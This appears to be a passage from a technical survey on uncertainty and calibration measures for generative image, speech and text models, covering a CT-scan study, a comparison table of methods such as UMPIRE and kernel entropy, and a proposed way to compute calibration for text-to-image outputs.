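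One study tested six uncertainty methods on 1,316 image slices from 20 patients. One method repeats the generation with different starting noise. Another, Monte Carlo dropout, randomly switches off parts of the network on each run, and was among the best for single pixels, regions and whole images. Uncertainty reliably flagged severe failures but did poorly at ranking good images by quality. Imperfect labels may be one reason. The model's outlines overlapped those of three independent programs by 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so the quality grades can't distinguish very small differences.

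### Which measures have calibration tests

Most of this work tests ranking or correlation.

| Measure | Output | Calibration | Ranking or correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMPIRE | Text about images, speech and video | ECE | AUROC |
| UMPIRE | Generated images and sounds | – | Correlation with CLIP or CLAP |
| Kernel entropy | Generated digits and speech | – | Correlation with kernel score |
| Kernel entropy | Text answers | – | AUROC |
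| *Pinocchio* | Generated images | – | AUROC |
| The six methods for CT scans | Generated images | – | AUROC, correlation and rejection curves |

Measuring calibration requires an outcome to compare with the confidence. Flores and colleagues note that calibration is well defined for outcomes that are right or wrong, but that graded quality still needs suitable metrics. For example, a CLIP score of 0.3 doesn't mean that an image has a 30% chance of being right.

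*Conformal Reliability* (2026) evaluates text-to-image models with conformal prediction, which builds sets of outputs that contain the true one at a chosen rate, here 90%. This rate is an average across sets, not the probability that a particular picture is right.

Researchers could split the prompt into requirements that each image either meets or doesn't. For "a green banana on a red plate", suppose seven of ten sampled images have a green banana and nine have a red plate. The shares, 0.7 and 0.9, could serve as the confidence that another image will meet each requirement. Over many prompts, researchers could compute an ECE by comparing these confidences with human labels, as they do for the claims in a long answer. Details the prompt doesn't specify, such as the background and the shape of the plate, would not affect the result.
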